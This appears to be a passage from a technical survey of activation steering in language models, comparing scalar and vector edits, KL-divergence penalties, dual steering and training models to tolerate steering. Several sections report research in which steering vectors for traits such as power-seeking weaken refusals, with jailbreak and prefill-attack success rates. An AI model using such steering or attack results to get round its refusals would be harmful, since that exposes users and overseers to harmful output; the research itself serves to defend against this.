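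These weights cannot be calculated in advance, so Stoehr and colleagues searched over them. A weighted sum can still miss some trade-offs, however fine the search. The researchers trained the parameters with Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser, for 25 passes through the data, starting from random values very close to zero.

### What the search found

The first task, country–capital conflicts, gives the model a false statement and then a question, as in "The capital of Germany is Paris. Q: What is the capital of Germany? A:". The correct answer is "Berlin", which the model learned in training, rather than "Paris", which appears in the prompt. The second task uses a version of the indirect-object sentences that Wang and colleagues used for their circuit, such as "When Anne met with Tom, Tom gave the book to".

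For the main comparison, Stoehr and colleagues intervened on the attention and feedforward outputs at every layer and position of GPT-2 small. They tried 0, 1, 10 and 100 for the margin and for each of the two weights, which makes 64 combinations per method. When evaluating on test prompts, they set the margin to 0, left the KL term unchanged, and measured minimality by counting the parameters that reached the 0.01 cut-off.

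Scalars and vectors each accounted for around half of the points on the Pareto frontier between effectiveness and faithfulness. In both tasks, scalars accounted for about 85% of the points on the frontier between effectiveness and minimality.

The even split means that neither method dominates the other, but they may still differ in performance, because a share of points doesn't measure how far apart the points are. Each frontier also covers only two of the three aims. An intervention can be on the effectiveness–minimality frontier and still disturb other tokens badly, so the 85% isn't evidence that scalars usually meet all three aims together.

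Vectors were generally more effective than scalars on the training prompts but lost much of that advantage on the test prompts. Interventions that were highly effective in training also tended to be unfaithful in testing. Stoehr and colleagues attribute both results to overfitting, since vectors have hundreds of times as many parameters as scalars. If so, the KL term preserves unrelated outputs better on the training prompts than on other prompts.

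The scalars produced readable maps. For the prompt "When Anne met with Tom, Anne gave the book to" in GPT-2 XL, training strengthened the activations at "Tom" around layers 15 to 20 and weakened those at "Anne". These scalars acted on the residual stream, which makes them a little harder to interpret than scalars on a block's output. Because of normalisation, doubling the activation leaves the next block's input at that position unchanged, but it doubles the weight of the information collected so far relative to whatever later blocks add.

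Scores from other methods can also serve as scalars. Stoehr and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small on a conflict prompt about Poland. *Activation patching* swaps in activations from a corrupted prompt, one location at a time, and records how far the logit difference moves. Used as scalars, these scores could flip the answer on that prompt and on one about Germany, and so could a faster gradient-based approximation. *Direct logit attribution*, which scores activations by how well they align with the output matrix's rows for the answer tokens, failed on the Poland prompt. At least for prompts this simple, scalars that steer can be found without training on the three-term objective. Training also sets their scale, so trained scalars are meant to flip the answer between $\beta = -1$ and $\beta = 1$, while patching scores may need some other value of $\beta$.

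### Transfer to new prompts

In a separate experiment with GPT-2 small, Stoehr and colleagues trained all three interventions on the capitals task with the same settings. They then measured effectiveness, for which zero is the best score, on the training prompts, on test prompts from the same template and on prompts from a different template of the same length.

| Intervention | Training prompts | Test prompts | New template |
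|---|---|---|---|
| Scalars | −0.99 | −1.57 | −2.66 |
| Vectors | **−0.06** | **−0.12** | −2.16 |
| Dynamic scalars | −0.11 | −0.30 | **−2.10** |

Scalars did worst in every column. They were already far behind on the training prompts, so overfitting can't explain the gap. The result also seems to conflict with the claim that scalars are about as effective as vectors. One possible reason is that the frontier includes the best result from 64 settings, while the table uses a single setting that may have suited scalars poorly. If so, scalars can match vectors but need more careful tuning.

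The last column is hard to judge because the table has no row for the unsteered model. With a margin of 0, an intervention with no effect scores minus the absolute gap between the two logits, because it fails by the full gap at one sign and not at all at the other. If the average gap on the new template were 2.1, dynamic scalars would have done no better there than no steering. Stoehr and colleagues nevertheless call the generalisation of vectors strong, and find it surprising for parameters tied to fixed positions. They suggest that much of the steering happens at the last token, whose role stays the same when the template changes.

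They also tested dynamic scalars across tasks, with prompts of varying length:

| Trained on | Tested on capitals | Tested on indirect objects |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | −0.13 | −2.2 |
| Indirect objects | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Both | −0.29 | −1.3 |

Scalars trained on both tasks did almost as well as scalars trained only on the task being tested. But even the scalars trained only on the indirect-object task fell short by an average of 1.2 logits on it, so dynamic scalars learned the capitals task much better than the indirect-object task.

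### Counting parameters instead of locations

The case for scalars is based mostly on the 85% figure, which depends heavily on the counting rule. Stoehr and colleagues define minimality by the number of locations but count parameters. The two counts are the same for scalars, which have one parameter per location, but very different for vectors, which have many.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers and activations with 768 entries. An 18-token prompt with two sites per layer gives $12 \times 18 \times 2 = 432$ locations. Scaling all of them gives a count of at most 432, while adding a vector at one location can give a count of 768. Under this rule, an edit to one location can therefore rank as less minimal than an edit to all 432, which is the reverse of the definition.

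The cut-off of 0.01 also means something different for each method. A scalar of 0.01 changes an activation by 1% of its length, while an entry of 0.01 in a vector is an absolute amount that may be large or small relative to the activation.

This can even favour vectors. Stoehr and colleagues typically used a learning rate of 0.0001 for vectors and 0.001 for scalars when training on a single prompt. Adam usually moves each parameter by at most about the learning rate per step, so after 25 steps every vector entry would be about 0.0025 or less, below the cut-off, while scalars could reach 0.025. With these settings, the count might be zero for vectors that edit every location. Stoehr and colleagues don't give the learning rates used for the frontiers, so it is hard to tell how much the cut-off affected the 85%.

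The $\ell_1$ term introduces the same imbalance during training. In the miniature model, the scalars 0.5 and −1 produce the same activations, and therefore the same output, as the vector $(1, -1)$. But the penalty is 1.5 for the scalars and 2 for the vector, so the full objective is −3.24 for the scalars and −3.74 for the vector.

In a real model the difference is much larger. Suppose an activation in GPT-2 small has length 10 and a scalar of 0.5 lengthens it by 5. The penalty on the scalar is 0.5. The penalty on a vector that makes the same change is 5 if the vector has a single nonzero entry, and about 139 if its length is spread evenly over 768 entries. The same $\lambda_M$ therefore penalizes the vector 10 to 277 times as heavily as the scalar. Because the search tried no value of $\lambda_M$ between 0 and 1, vectors had either no size penalty or one far stricter than scalars had.

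A fairer rule would count each edited location once, however many parameters the edit uses. *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning* (Lai, Fraser and Titov, 2025) uses a penalty of this kind. The method, JoLA, can edit the output of any attention head by adding a vector, by scaling, or both. Each head has one gate for each operation. The penalty is the sum of the probabilities that the gates are not fully closed, so it does not depend on the number of entries in a vector.

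Lai and colleagues also compared the two operations directly and found that adding vectors consistently improved performance more than scaling did. They worked mainly with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and their scaling was more flexible than activation scaling because it used a separate factor for each entry of the activation. But they were adapting models to tasks such as commonsense reasoning, with 200 training examples each, and didn't need to steer in two directions or preserve unrelated outputs. The result therefore doesn't settle which operation is better for steering, but it is evidence against assuming that scaling works as well as adding vectors outside small models and two-answer tasks.

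### Directions that differ between runs

Stoehr and colleagues have another argument for scalars. They trained vectors for GPT-2 XL five times on the same prompt and measured how much training changed the vector's length and direction at each location. They then ranked the locations by each measure and compared the rankings between runs with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

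The correlation between runs was 0.979 for length and 0.350 for direction. They concluded that the directions differ from run to run while the pattern of lengths stays fairly constant. The lengths and the scalars also highlighted similar token positions. If this is right, the reproducible part of a set of trained vectors is close to one number per location, which scalars provide with far fewer parameters.

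The figure for direction is weaker evidence than it seems. Training starts from tiny random vectors, and two unrelated vectors with 1,600 entries are almost always nearly perpendicular. The cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between a vector's values at the start and end of training should therefore be close to 1 at every location, whatever direction the vector ends up in, and the plotted values are. Ranking locations by such similar values mostly ranks noise, so five runs could all reach the same final directions and still produce a low correlation.

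A better test compares the final vectors with each other. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) did this with Gemma 3 12B in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. In one of their tasks, the model sees inputs and outputs of a Python function hidden behind a codename and then has to describe the function. They trained a steering vector for the codename five times with different random seeds, and the vectors had low cosine similarity with one another. This supports the conclusion about direction on a larger model, although the task is very different.

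One explanation is that many directions have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, start from the fact that a small edit $v$ changes the logits by approximately $Jv$, where the matrix $J$ contains the rate at which each logit responds to each entry of the activation. If some other vector $v_0$ satisfies $J v_0 = 0$, then

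$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

and, to this approximation, nobody can distinguish $v$ from $v + v_0$ by looking at the output.

Suppose the activations in the miniature model had a third entry that no logit depended on. The vectors $(1, -1, 0)$ and $(1, -1, 5)$ would then produce identical outputs, so they would have the same effectiveness and KL divergence. Their $\ell_1$ norms would be 2 and 7, so only the minimality penalty in the three-term objective would favour the first. If the weight on that penalty were zero, the objective would not penalise the part of a vector that has no effect on the output.

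Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with five traits, including formality and sentiment. They added a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to the steering vector and scored the resulting text with classifiers. Across ten random vectors per trait, the average difference in scores was 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below their 0.2 threshold for a negligible difference. This test is demanding only if the steering vector is short. If the steering vector has length 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns it by about 6 degrees, so we would expect similar behaviour anyway.

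Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared the usual difference of averages with the direction in which the activations vary most. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54, yet their scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. They take this as striking evidence that very different vectors can be equivalent. But two vectors pointing in largely opposite directions would also score alike if neither had much effect on sentiment.

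Scalars may have a similar problem. A single prompt constrains 912 scalars only weakly, so many combinations could flip its answer equally well. Stoehr and colleagues acknowledge that a larger margin, noisier starting values, longer training or a weaker $\ell_1$ penalty all move the scalars further from zero, so the map depends partly on these settings. They report correlations between runs only for vectors, so it is unclear whether scalars would produce the same map each time.

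## Penalties on changes to the output distribution

Most penalties on outputs use KL divergence, like the faithfulness term in the three-term objective, but they differ in which distribution comes first, which vocabulary tokens they include, which prompts they use and how much of the response they cover. Each of these choices can change which edit scores best. Stoehr and colleagues put the steered distribution first, include the whole vocabulary, compute the penalty on the same prompts they steer, and cover only the next token.

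### Which distribution comes first

Putting the steered model first heavily penalises edits that make unlikely tokens likely, as in the earlier example. The order also matters when an edit removes likely tokens. Suppose the original model gives two good continuations a probability of 0.495 each and a nonsense token 0.01. One edit reduces the probability of one good continuation to almost zero, and another puts half the probability on the nonsense token.

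| Edit | Steered probabilities | KL, steered first | KL, original first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses a good continuation | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.63 | 1.59 |
| Adds nonsense | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 1.61 | 0.64 |

The KL divergence penalizes lost options only lightly when the steered model comes first. An edit that keeps half of the original probability mass in its old proportions and deletes the rest has a penalty of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. With the original model first, the penalty for the same edit is infinite, because the original model still produces tokens that the steered model never would. Putting the original model first therefore suits someone who wants to keep variety, or a habit such as refusing harmful requests. Putting the steered model first is the natural choice for someone worried about garbled text.

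Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, illustrate the asymmetry of the KL divergence by looking for the distribution closest to two others. They gave MetaCLIP 2, a model that matches text with images, the captions "a black dog" and "a white dog". When the new distribution was the first argument of the KL divergence, minimising the divergence raised the probability of a picture of a black-and-white dog, which fits both captions. When the new distribution was the second argument, the result was an average of the two original distributions. They compare the first result to AND and the second to OR.

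The order hardly matters for weak steering, because the two versions then agree closely. They differ noticeably once the edit is strong enough to make likely tokens rare or rare tokens likely.

### Separating the intended change from the rest

Because the penalty of Stoehr and colleagues covers the answer tokens too, it mixes the intended change with the side effects. A simple identity separates them. Let $P$ be the original distribution and $Q$ the steered one. Let $a_0$ and $a$ be the total probability of the answer tokens under $P$ and $Q$. Write $P_A$ and $Q_A$ for the shares within the answers, and $P_R$ and $Q_R$ for the shares within the remaining tokens, each rescaled to sum to 1. An answer token then has probability $a\,Q_A(i)$ under the steered model and $a_0\,P_A(i)$ under the original. The logarithm of their ratio splits into $\ln(a/a_0)$ and $\ln(Q_A(i)/P_A(i))$. Doing the same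 for the remaining tokens and averaging gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P) = \left[ a \ln\frac{a}{a_0} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-a_0} \right] + a\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q_A \,\|\, P_A) + (1-a)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q_R \,\|\, P_R)$$

The bracket measures probability moved between the answers and the rest. The other two terms measure changes within the answers and within the rest.

In a hypothetical example, the original distribution over four tokens is (0.6, 0.3, 0.06, 0.04). The first two tokens are the answers, and three edits each make the second answer more likely than the first. The arithmetic does not come from any published source.

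| Edit | Steered probabilities | Mass moved | Within answers | Within rest | Full KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30, 0.60, 0.06, 0.04 | 0 | 0.208 | 0 | 0.208 |
| B | 0.35, 0.55, 0.01, 0.09 | 0 | 0.145 | 0.055 | 0.200 |
| C | 0.10, 0.20, 0.42, 0.28 | 1.033 | 0.069 | 0 | 1.102 |

Edit A swaps the answers' probabilities and leaves everything else unchanged, as a faithful edit should. Edit B also flips the answers but scrambles the probabilities of the other two tokens. The full KL divergence is lower for B, so a penalty on it favours the less faithful edit. B flips the answers less strongly, which lowers the divergence by 0.063 nats, while scrambling the other tokens adds only 0.055 nats because they hold a tenth of the probability.

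The hinge loss of Stoehr and colleagues does not always correct this. With a margin of 0, both edits fully satisfy the effectiveness term, and B scores better because its penalty is lower. With a margin of 1, A scores better because it comes closer to the target, unless the penalty weight is very large. Putting the original model first gives penalties of 0.208 for A and 0.217 for B, which narrowly ranks them in the right order. If B had left the last two tokens at 0.02 and 0.08, its penalty would be 0.180, again lower than A's.

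Penalising only the KL divergence within the rest, without the weight $1-a$, gives 0 for A and 0.551 for B, but also 0 for edit C, which moves most of the probability away from the answers while keeping the other tokens in proportion. To penalise both B and C, we can add the mass term to the weighted term for the rest. This is equivalent to merging the answers into a single token and computing the KL divergence on the resulting distribution, and it gives 0 for A, 0.055 for B and 1.033 for C. It is the simplest form of *off-target KL*. B's penalty is small again, which is reasonable if what matters is how often the scrambling would affect the output. The unweighted penalty suits someone who wants the rare tokens preserved anyway, though it also reacts to noise among tokens that the model would hardly ever produce.

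All of this requires a list of answer tokens. That list is short for the prompt "Rome is in", but there isn't one for sycophancy, because a model can agree with a user in too many ways to list.

### Protecting chosen tokens on chosen prompts

When nobody can list the tokens that steering should change, it may still be possible to list some that it should not. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, started from CAA vectors for traits such as corrigibility and power-seeking, which made models easier to jailbreak. They searched for a direction to remove from each vector so that the model would go back to refusing. On harmful prompts their loss covers only a small set $S$ of tokens that tend to begin refusals, such as "I" and "cannot":

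$$D_S(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{s \in S} P(s) \ln \frac{P(s)}{Q(s)}$$

They avoided the full KL divergence because it would also penalise changes to other tokens, which may be what makes the steering work.

A KL sum over only part of the vocabulary is not a true divergence and can be negative. If the refusal tokens have a total probability of 0.6 in the original model and 0.8 in the steered model, in the same proportions, the sum is $0.6 \ln(0.6/0.8) = -0.17$, while the full KL divergence is at least 0.10. Minimising the partial sum therefore pushes refusal above its original level. Li and Kasneci accept this as long as the model does not start refusing harmless requests.

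On harmless prompts they reverse the order, putting the steered model first. If steering raises the probability of refusal tokens from 0.05 to 0.2, the sum is $0.2 \ln 4 = 0.28$. With the original model first, it would be −0.07, so the loss would reward the new refusals. On a third set of prompts, which bring out the steered trait, they use the full KL divergence between the model with the corrected vector and the model with the uncorrected one.

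On Qwen2.5-7B, steering raised the average share of successful jailbreaks from 24.5% to 35.0%, and the corrected vectors lowered it to 15.7%. This is below the unsteered rate, which is consistent with a loss that keeps falling as refusals increase. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering raised the share from 1.5% to 12.5%, and the corrected vectors lowered it to 2.3%.

Using separate prompts also avoids penalizing the intended change. On a prompt where steering should have no effect, every change is a side effect, so the penalty can use the full KL divergence without first separating out the tokens that steering is meant to affect. However, the penalty can miss side effects that don't appear on the chosen prompts. For example, a KL penalty on everyday requests would probably have missed the weakness to jailbreaks that Goyal and Daumé found.

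### From one token to a whole response

A penalty on the next token is enough when the answer is one token long. For longer responses, the relevant quantity is the KL divergence between two distributions over whole texts $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio becomes a sum:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_y Q(y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln \frac{Q(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{P(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

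The term for position $t$ does not depend on any later token, and the probabilities of the possible continuations sum to 1, so they drop out. Averaging over $y_t$ for a fixed beginning $y_{<t}$ gives an ordinary next-token KL divergence. The result is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim Q} \Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big( Q(\cdot \mid y_{<t}) \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid y_{<t}) \big) \Big]$$

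The prefixes $y_{<t}$ come from the steered model. Suppose the first token is "yes" or "no", with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 originally and 0.5 each after steering. This token adds 0.51 nats to the penalty, as computed earlier. After "yes" the two models agree. After "no" the steered model always writes a word that has a probability of 0.37 under the original, which adds about 1 nat. The total for the whole response is $0.51 + 0.5 \times 1 = 1.01$ nats. Summing the same terms over text written by the original model would give $0.51 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.61$ nats, because that text rarely begins with "no".

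This penalty is hard to minimise by gradient descent because it depends on text generated by the steered model. An edit at the first position changes the first prediction directly, but it also changes how often the model generates "no", which leads to the later part of the penalty. This indirect effect can't be calculated exactly for long responses, because that would require going through every possible text. The standard estimate samples texts from the steered model. At each position $t$ in a sampled text, it multiplies the gradient of $\ln Q(y_t \mid y_{<t})$ by the sum of the log-ratios at all later positions.

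In the example, the indirect part of the derivative with respect to the probability of "no" is 1, but a single sampled text gives an estimate of either 0 or 2, depending on its first word. In a response of several hundred tokens, the later log-ratios add up to a large number that varies widely between samples, and this number multiplies the gradient at every earlier position. It then takes many samples for the errors to average out.

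Entesari and colleagues separate the gradient into these two parts and prove that the indirect part shrinks with the square of the steering vectors' lengths. For weak steering, they therefore omit the indirect part and approximate the direct part using the Fisher matrix. The guarantee holds for a fixed response length and offers little assurance for strong steering.

Putting the original model first avoids the noise altogether. The beginnings then come from the original model, which the edit does not affect, so researchers can generate the texts once and reuse them. Li and Kasneci stored the first 4 tokens of the original model's answers, enough to include an opening like "I cannot help". To preserve the steered trait, they stored 16 tokens written by the model with the uncorrected vector. The drawback is that the stored texts can underrepresent what the steered model writes. In the yes/no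 example, half of the steered model's responses begin with "no", but only a tenth of the stored texts do, so the training data contain little of what the steered model would write after it diverges from the original.

### Adding a reward

Sometimes the aim of steering is a high score from some judge of whole responses, such as a test suite for generated code. With $R(y)$ for the score, the usual objective is

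$$\max_Q \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}[R(y)] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P)$$

If $Q$ could be any distribution at all, the best choice would be the *exponentially tilted* distribution

$$Q^*(y) = \frac{P(y)\, e^{R(y)/\lambda}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} P(y')\, e^{R(y')/\lambda}$$

To see why, write $R(y)$ as $\lambda \ln e^{R(y)/\lambda}$ and collect the logarithms. The objective becomes

$$\lambda \ln Z - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, Q^*)$$

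Since $\lambda \ln Z$ does not depend on $Q$ and a KL divergence cannot be negative, the maximum is at $Q = Q^*$.

Suppose the miniature model starts with probabilities of 0.67 for "Italy", 0.24 for "France" and 0.09 for "ruins", and only "France" earns a reward, of 1. With $\lambda = 1$, the optimal probabilities are 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. With $\lambda = 0.5$, they are 0.26, 0.71 and 0.04. "Italy" remains 7.4 times as likely as "ruins" throughout, because tilting preserves the proportions between responses with equal rewards. The full KL penalty therefore does not scramble unrelated tokens here, even though it covers the whole vocabulary. Scrambling like edit B's occurs when the available edits can't produce the optimal distribution.

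In the miniature model, adding $(2, 3)$ to the activation gives exactly the optimum for $\lambda = 1$, since two numbers are enough to control the proportions of three tokens. Gemma 3 4B has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens and activations with only a few thousand entries, so almost all distributions over its vocabulary are unreachable. The optimum is even harder to reach for whole responses, because the ideal distribution for the tenth token depends on the nine tokens before it, while Entesari and colleagues use one vector per position, whatever the model has written so far. They conclude that steering generally cannot reach $Q^*$. By the identity above, the best it can do is the reachable distribution with the smallest $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, Q^*)$.

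The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the reward that a given steering vector optimises. Adding $v$ to the final activation raises the logit of token $i$ by $w_i \cdot v$, where $w_i$ is that token's row in the output matrix. This multiplies the token's probability by $e^{w_i \cdot v}$ before rescaling. Adding any vector at the last layer therefore produces the optimal distribution, at $\lambda = 1$, for a reward of $w_i \cdot v$. For the earlier vector $(-1, 1)$, the implied rewards are −1 for "Italy", 1 for "France" and 1.5 for "ruins", so adding this vector to promote "France" optimises a reward that is higher for "ruins".

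### Dual steering

KL divergence can also be used without a penalty weight. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) bounds the KL divergence that a vector can cause and uses the bound to scale the vector's strength. Park and colleagues fix the size of the intended effect and look for the edit that achieves it with the least KL divergence.

Park and colleagues begin with a *linear probe*, a direction $\beta$ for which $\beta \cdot h$ determines how strongly the model's output expresses a concept, such as female rather than male. Ordinary steering, which they call *Euclidean steering*, adds a multiple of $\beta$ to the activation. This is the shortest edit that reaches a given value of $\beta \cdot h$, but it may not be the one that changes the output least. They therefore minimise $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)$ over all final activations with the desired value of $\beta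 \cdot h$.

The solution has a simple form. Let $\mu(h) = \sum_i p_i w_i$ be the average of the output matrix's rows, weighted by the token probabilities at activation $h$. The gradient of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)$ with respect to the new activation $h'$ is $\mu(h') - \mu(h)$. At the minimum, no move that keeps $\beta \cdot h'$ constant can lower the divergence any further, so the gradient must be parallel to $\beta$:

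$$\mu(h') = \mu(h) + t\beta$$

*Dual steering* therefore adds the probe to the average row, and then finds the activation that produces this new average.

In the miniature model, the logits of "Italy" and "France" are the two entries of the activation, so $\beta = (-1, 1)$ is a perfect probe for the choice between them. To make "France" lead by 1, Euclidean steering adds $(-1, 1)$ and raises "ruins" from 0.09 to 0.31. Dual steering adds $(2, 4)$, the vector that swapped the two countries and left "ruins" at 0.09. This edit moves the average row from $(0.62, 0.33)$ to $(0.20, 0.76)$, a step of about 0.42 along $\beta$. Off-target KL, with the original model as the first argument, is 0.14 nats for the Euclidean edit and 0 for the dual one.

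#### Why the order of the distributions matters here

Park and colleagues prove that dual steering also minimises off-target KL, under an assumption about how the concept relates to the vocabulary. They sort tokens into pairs that differ only in the concept, such as "father" and "mother", and neutral tokens such as "friend". They assume that the concept splits every pair in the same ratio. With the original model first, the KL divergence is then

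$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = a_0\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P^W \,\|\, Q^W) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P^Z \,\|\, Q^Z)$$

Here $a_0$ is the original total probability of all the pairs, $W$ is the split within each pair, and $Z$ is the off-target distribution, in which each pair counts as one token. Fixing the target value of $\beta \cdot h$ also fixes $W$, and $a_0$ depends only on the original model. The on-target term is then constant, so minimising the full KL divergence also minimises the off-target KL. The full KL was misleading for edits A and B earlier because their on-target effects differed, which let B offset its off-target damage with a weaker flip.

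With the steered model first, the weight on the on-target term is the *steered* probability of the pairs, so an edit can lower that weight by moving probability from the pairs to neutral tokens. In the miniature model, the smallest edit by that measure that still makes "France" lead by 1 would raise the probability of "ruins" from 0.09 to 0.14. Park and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why Euclidean steering leaks probability to unrelated tokens, since adding a vector solves a minimisation of this kind, with the steered model first.

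#### Computing and testing it

There is no direct formula for $h'$, so Park and colleagues take many small steps. At each one they solve

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w)\, \Delta h = \varepsilon \beta$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(w)$ is the covariance of the output rows under the current token probabilities (the Fisher matrix for the last layer). When the model is nearly certain, this can fail. If it considers only "father" and "uncle" possible, the covariance contains no variation from "father" to "mother" and the equation has no solution. They add a small multiple of the identity matrix to the covariance, which makes the first steps spread probability over more tokens until the concept direction becomes available. To keep the cost down, they use only the 20,000 most likely tokens at each step.

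They tested the method on Gemma 3 4B with web text and concepts such as verb tense and English versus French, using a list of over 300 token pairs. For one sentence ending "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", steering towards the third person should change the next word from "maintain" to "maintains". Euclidean steering moved much of the probability to unrelated words such as "to" along the way, while dual steering moved it directly between the verb forms. Across concepts, dual steering generally gave lower off-target KL at the same probability of the target concept. Matching that probability makes the comparison fair, since neither method can look better just by steering less. The paper shows the results as curves, so the average advantage is hard to quantify.

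Dual steering's advantage also depends on the vector. When the direction was the difference between average activations, as in CAA, Euclidean steering often had low off-target KL too, though it could still reorder the off-target tokens. The probes were also imperfect. At the same value of $\beta \cdot h$, dual-steered activations usually expressed the concept less than natural activations did, which violates an assumption of the theorem.

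The bigger limitation is that the proof and the experiments cover only the last layer, where one matrix and a softmax turn the activation into the output. Most steering is done in the middle layers, which Park and colleagues leave to future work.

### Training the model to tolerate steering

So far, the model has been a given and only the edit has been up for choice. In June 2024, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, did the reverse and trained the model so that steering would disturb it less. In *KL-then-steer*, the KL penalty appears only during this training:

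$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{v, x} \Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big( Q_{\theta, v}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid x) \big) \Big]$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the weights of the model being trained, $Q_{\theta,v}$ is that model with steering vector $v$ added, and $P$ is the original, unmodified model. The texts $x$ are ordinary chat requests, on which steering should change nothing. The penalty takes the steered distribution as its first argument and covers the full vocabulary.

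Stickland and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 200,000 such examples, which took about 12 hours on one GPU. They made the vectors by contrasting sentences about bad concepts, such as crime, with sentences about harmless ones, such as tennis, and varied the vectors' strength at random. They used no vector in one of every eight batches, which helped the model keep its normal quality when it wasn't steered.

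Stickland and colleagues found that vectors for refusal still worked after this training on jailbreak prompts, which look very different from the requests in training. They acknowledge that the training should, in principle, make the model immune to steering in general. The table gives their results for two kinds of attack. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the opening of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. MT-Bench is a set of 80 conversations that GPT-4 grades for quality.

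| Model | Strength (absolute value) | Jailbreaks that succeed | Prefill attacks that succeed | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| Original | 0.5 | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| Original | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
| KL-then-steer | 0 | 20.4% | 90% | 6.63 |
| KL-then-steer | 0.5 | 17.7% | 88% | 6.43 |
| KL-then-steer | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 5.17 |

At a steering strength of 0.75, both models resist attacks equally well, but the trained model scores 5.17 for quality and the original scores 4.67. Training recovers about a quarter of the quality that the original model loses when steered. At 0.5, training recovers most of the lost quality, but steering barely affects prefill attacks.

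The abstract's claim of 44% fewer jailbreaks is for the method combined with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fine-tunes a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The paper's tables list two versions of this combination, which with steering have jailbreak rates of 13.5% and 10.6%, or 33% and 48% below the original model's. Most of this reduction comes from DPO, since the two DPO models reached 14.3% and 12.9% without steering or KL training.

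The same trained model also did better when steered with a vector against sycophancy, which was not used in training. At strength 1, it chose the user's suggested answer 35% of the time and the correct answer 41% of the time, compared with 41% and 37% for the original model. Some of the gap in sycophancy existed before steering, when the trained model chose the suggested answer 68% of the time and the original model 71%.

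#### Replacing one block

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, pursue a similar aim but replace only one part of the model. At the steering layer, they swap the feedforward block for a *transcoder*, a wider network that imitates the block while activating few of its units at a time. They train it together with a temporary steering vector on three losses of equal weight:

- with steering on, a loss for the target behaviour;
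- with steering on, the KL divergence from the original model on harmful requests, so that refusals survive;
- with steering off, the KL divergence from the original model on all the training data.

Both KL terms take the original model as their first argument and use up to 128 tokens of that model's responses (or existing text for general data), so they avoid the noisy gradient. Yu and colleagues then discard the temporary vector, freeze the transcoder and fit any steering method, which needs no penalty of its own.

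They steered three models towards corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, and tested them on harmful requests from three data sets not used in training. The table shows each measure before and after steering with CAA. The corrigibility score is the average probability of choosing the corrigible answer from two options.

| Model | Corrigibility, original model | Corrigibility, with transcoder | Harmful requests that succeed, original model | Harmful requests that succeed, with transcoder |
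|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 77.1 → 80.3 | 78.5 → 79.5 | 11.4% → 45.9% | 10.9% → 14.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.7 → 83.2 | 79.3 → 82.2 | 17.2% → 25.8% | 16.3% → 14.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2 → 81.5 | 78.2 → 84.1 | 10.9% → 32.8% | 11.1% → 12.3% |

The side effects nearly vanish with the transcoder, perhaps partly because steering has less effect. On Gemma 3 4B, steering raises the corrigibility score by 1.0 point with the transcoder and 3.2 points without it. If damage grows with the square of the effect, a third of the effect would cause about a ninth of the damage, which is close to what happened. On Gemma 3 12B, the weaker effect explains only part of the reduction. Steering keeps about 70% of its effect there, so harmful answers should rise by about half of the 22 points seen without the transcoder, but they rose by 1 point.

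Yu and colleagues also chose the protected behaviour in advance and trained for it. The test requests came from new sources but were still harmful requests, so the main results don't show whether the training reduces the damage steering does to other behaviours. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) evaluated steering methods more broadly, scoring them on eleven kinds of side effect in two Gemma 2 models. Side effects generally grew with the strength of the intended effect, and no activation steering method dominated asking for the behaviour in the prompt.

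## Penalties on the size and number of changes to activations

Computing a KL penalty means running the model with and without the edit and comparing the outputs. A penalty on the edit itself takes less computation because it depends only on the numbers that make up the edit. But it doesn't measure changes in the output, so it protects other behaviour only to the extent that small or sparse edits do less damage. Stoehr and colleagues used the $\ell_1$ norm as this penalty. Other norms lead to quite different edits.

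### How each norm shrinks an edit

Suppose the loss for the intended effect is quadratic in a single parameter $x$ and has its minimum at $u$. With an $\ell_1$ penalty, the total is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(x - u)^2 + \lambda |x|$$

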